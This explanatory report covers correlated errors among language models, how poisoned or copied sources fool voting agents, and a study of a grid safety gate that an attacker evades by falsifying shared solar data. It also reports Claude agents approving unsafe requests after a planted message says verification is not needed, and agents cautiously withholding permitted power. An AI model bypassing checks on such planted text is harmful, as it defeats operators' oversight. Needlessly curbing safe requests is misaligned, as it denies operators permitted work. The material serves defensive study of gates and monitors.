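Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, each model is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10. These figures fit at least two cases. All three models might be wrong on the same 10 questions, with each also wrong alone on 10 others, so the majority is wrong on 10 questions. Or each pair might share a different set of 10 errors, so the three are never all wrong together, but the majority is wrong on 30 questions.

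Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 math problems. All of them were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. On this test, a vote among the models' answers could have been right at most 94.8% of the time.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker would look for a false claim that all the models accept, rather than choose questions at random. The measured rates may therefore understate how often a panel of models would fail together under attack.

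### One source that looks like many

Even if the models err independently, they may all depend on the same information.

The simplest way to make one source look like several is to copy it. An attacker can publish the same false account number on ten pages in different words, and removing exact duplicates won't catch them. Treating similar pages as suspicious can also remove honest ones, as happened with GuardRAG.

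Honest authors can spread an attacker's false claim by copying it. Suppose a supplier's website shows a false account number, and a business directory and a trade newsletter both repeat it. The three pages have different owners and different wording, but their agreement shows only that the number was copied correctly and is not evidence that it was right. Or suppose six documents support an answer and three oppose it. The majority would survive if an attacker rewrote one of the six. But if four of the six repeat a single page, an attacker who changes that page before they copy it can turn 6–3 into 2–7.

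Agents that work separately can still rely on the same source. Three agents may each search for a supplier's account number, find the same directory listing and vote without seeing one another's answers. Keeping them apart stops one agent from persuading the others, but a false listing can still corrupt all three votes. Al-Eryani's agents, which shared measurements, had the same weakness. The designer should count how many different pages support an answer rather than how many agents do, or give each agent different material.

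An agent's memory can make one source look like two. Suppose an agent reads a false account number on a page on Monday and saves it as a note. When it reads the same page on Friday, the page appears to confirm the note. If someone corrects the page on Thursday, the agent instead sees two sources that appear to disagree, although the note is only an old copy of the page. To avoid these mistakes, the agent should record where and when it got each fact, and never count a note as separate from its original source.

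### Independence by provenance

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of safety checks for electricity grids, defines the provenance of a piece of evidence as the set of channels and records it depends on. Evidence can check a decision against a given attack only if its provenance contains nothing the attacker controls.

Applied to the invoice example, this gives:

| Evidence for the account number | Provenance |
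|---|---|
| Invoice sent by email | Supplier's mailbox |
| Accounting entry copied from the invoice | Supplier's mailbox, accounting system |
| Agent's note about the invoice | Supplier's mailbox, agent's memory |
| Supplier's website | Website |
| Phone call to the number in the signed contract | Contract file, phone line |

Suppose three of an agent's five pieces of evidence depend on the same mailbox, and the other two come from a website and a phone call. All five may agree, but an attacker who controls the mailbox can falsify three of them and win a majority. To guard against an attacker who can compromise any one origin, the agent can test each origin in turn by assuming that everything that depends on it is false. If the false evidence could outvote the rest, the agent needs more evidence from other origins. Alternatively, the agent can give the three mailbox items one vote between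 them, so that the website and the phone call can outvote them.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the threat. An attacker who steals the mailbox's password gets only the mailbox, but one who bribes the employee who manages the mailbox and the website can control both.

Sources with separate origins can still have correlated errors. Different people wrote the 27 programs of 1986, but they all worked from one specification and had to handle the same geometry. Avizienis used the term "fault leak" for the ways a mistake can reach supposedly separate teams, such as casual conversations, flawed manuals and a shared faulty compiler. For agents, the list would include a shared underlying model, search engine and instructions. Because nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, engineers also vary how a system gets its information, for example by measuring an aircraft's speed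 with instruments that work on different physical principles.

### A safety gate that shared the agent's evidence

Xia tested what happens when an agent and the software that checks it rely on the same evidence. Solar panels raise the voltage on local power lines, so a grid operator sometimes caps how much power they may feed in. In the study, an agent asks to lift some of these caps. A safety gate predicts the resulting voltages and is supposed to reject the request if any would exceed 1.05 times normal.

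The gate starts from an estimate of the present voltages and adds the rise predicted by a computer model of the grid. The agent uses the same estimate and model. Much of the estimate depends on data that solar installations report through their manufacturers' cloud services, and the simulated attacker controlled all of this data.

The attacker made the voltages look slightly lower than they were. The gate also checked its measurements against each other, but the grid had few spare sensors to check the solar data against. Typically, only about 1% of a change in an installation's reported power showed up as a mismatch. The gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests, 99% of which it would have rejected without the attack.

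Making the limit stricter worked poorly. Lowering it by 0.5% blocked half of the safe requests and still let through 71% of the unsafe ones. Lowering it by 1% blocked every safe request and still let through 22% of the unsafe ones.

#### Why asking again did not help

Xia's alternative gate reads four customers' electricity meters, which send their data through a separate channel. The table compares ways of checking a request. Its voltages are invented examples, given as multiples of the normal level, but the last column gives Xia's results. In this example, the true voltage is 1.038, and the request would raise it by 0.015 to an unsafe 1.053. The attacker has lowered the estimate to 1.034.

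| Check | Present voltage used | Predicted voltage | Decision | Unsafe requests approved in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the estimate | 1.034 | 1.049 | Approve | 95% |
| Ask the solar channel again and compare | 1.034 | 1.049 | Approve | 94% |
| Compare the meters with the estimate | 1.034 | 1.049 | Approve | 58% |
| Start from the meter readings instead | 1.038 | 1.053 | Reject | 3% |

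Reading the solar channel again does not help, because the attacker sends the same false value again. A second reading reduces random error, but it comes from the same source as the first.

Comparing the meters with the estimate also misses many attacks. A meter is typically off by about 0.003, so a gap of 0.004 is not suspicious, but it is enough to hide an unsafe request. The gate works much better when it repeats the safety calculation from the meter readings, because a small falsification of the solar data then doesn't affect the starting voltage.

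The full version of the gate also carries out part of the request as a trial and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests but rejected 22% of safe ones, whereas the original gate rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia made the test hard by choosing safe requests that were all within 1% of the limit. Most of the safe requests the gate rejected were within 0.5% of the limit, so it would reject a much smaller share in ordinary operation.

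#### Overruling the estimate or merging with it

An engineer might prefer to add the meter readings to the estimate, since more data usually makes an estimate better. Xia compared the options using the same four meters, with each gate set to reject 10% of safe requests on one set of cases. On new cases, the gates approved these shares of the unsafe requests:

- 8.4% when the meter readings could overrule the estimate;
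- 31.9% when the software merged them into the estimate;
- 10.4% when it merged them and also gave the solar data much less weight.

Merging did worse because many false readings of similar accuracy outweighed the four honest ones. Merging typically corrected only 16% of the attacker's shift at the metered points. In the example, that would raise the estimate from 1.034 to about 1.035, and the gate would still approve the request. Even with 16 meters, the merged estimate let through 15% of unsafe requests, about as many as the overruling check did with one meter.

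Giving the solar data less weight removed most of the difference, and the remaining two points could be chance. But to do this, the designer has to know in advance which channel to distrust. None of the settings carried over perfectly to the new cases, where every gate rejected 15–18% of safe requests instead of 10%.

Merging was better when fewer sources were bad. If the attacker controlled only the installations that had made the request, merging with less weight on the solar data let through 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than overruling did. Plain merging also beat overruling by 5.8 points when the operator had the wrong settings on file for an installation's voltage control. In such cases, merging can draw on plenty of sound data, while the overruling check uses only its four meters.

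#### When the attacker knows the gate

Xia then let the attacker choose an attack for each gate, knowing the gate's settings and which meters it would read. This exposed a dependence not accounted for in the original design. The meters supplied the present voltage, but the predicted rise still came from the computer model, which used the installations' own reports of their output. When an installation falsely reported running near full power, it appeared to have little left to add, so the model predicted too small a rise. The overruling gate then approved 87% of unsafe requests, and both merging gates approved 98%.

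The repaired gates calculated the rise from the caps the operator itself had set. Attacks designed for these gates succeeded against overruling in 20% of unsafe cases, against merging in 78%, and against merging with less weight on the solar data in 36%. The attacker chose from only 18 prepared attacks per case, so a wider search might succeed more often.

The meters and the grid model also shared a source of error, the operator's records of which power lines serve each home. A home connects to one or more of three lines, called phases, and a wrong entry makes the model inaccurate and causes the meter reading to be misinterpreted. With errors in these records and no attacker, the original gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full new gate approved 12%.

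### Claude agents with access to the meters

Xia also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as the agent, with tools that showed where each piece of data came from. Without any gate, they read the independent meters in 89–100% of cases, although Xia had expected them to accept the false estimate as the original gate did. None of the 174 unsafe requests under attack led to a voltage above the limit.

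The agents were less reliable when a message in the data stated that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet, out of 23 unsafe requests each. The new gate would have prevented seven of these eight violations.

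Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68–76% of the power requested even when the data was sound and the request safe, often by approving just part of a request. A simple script that trusted the estimate, combined with the new gate, released 96%.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's check as a tool. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all of them were errors that the check had missed. But a script that never called the check caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory, because the grid then carried out none of the script's requests.
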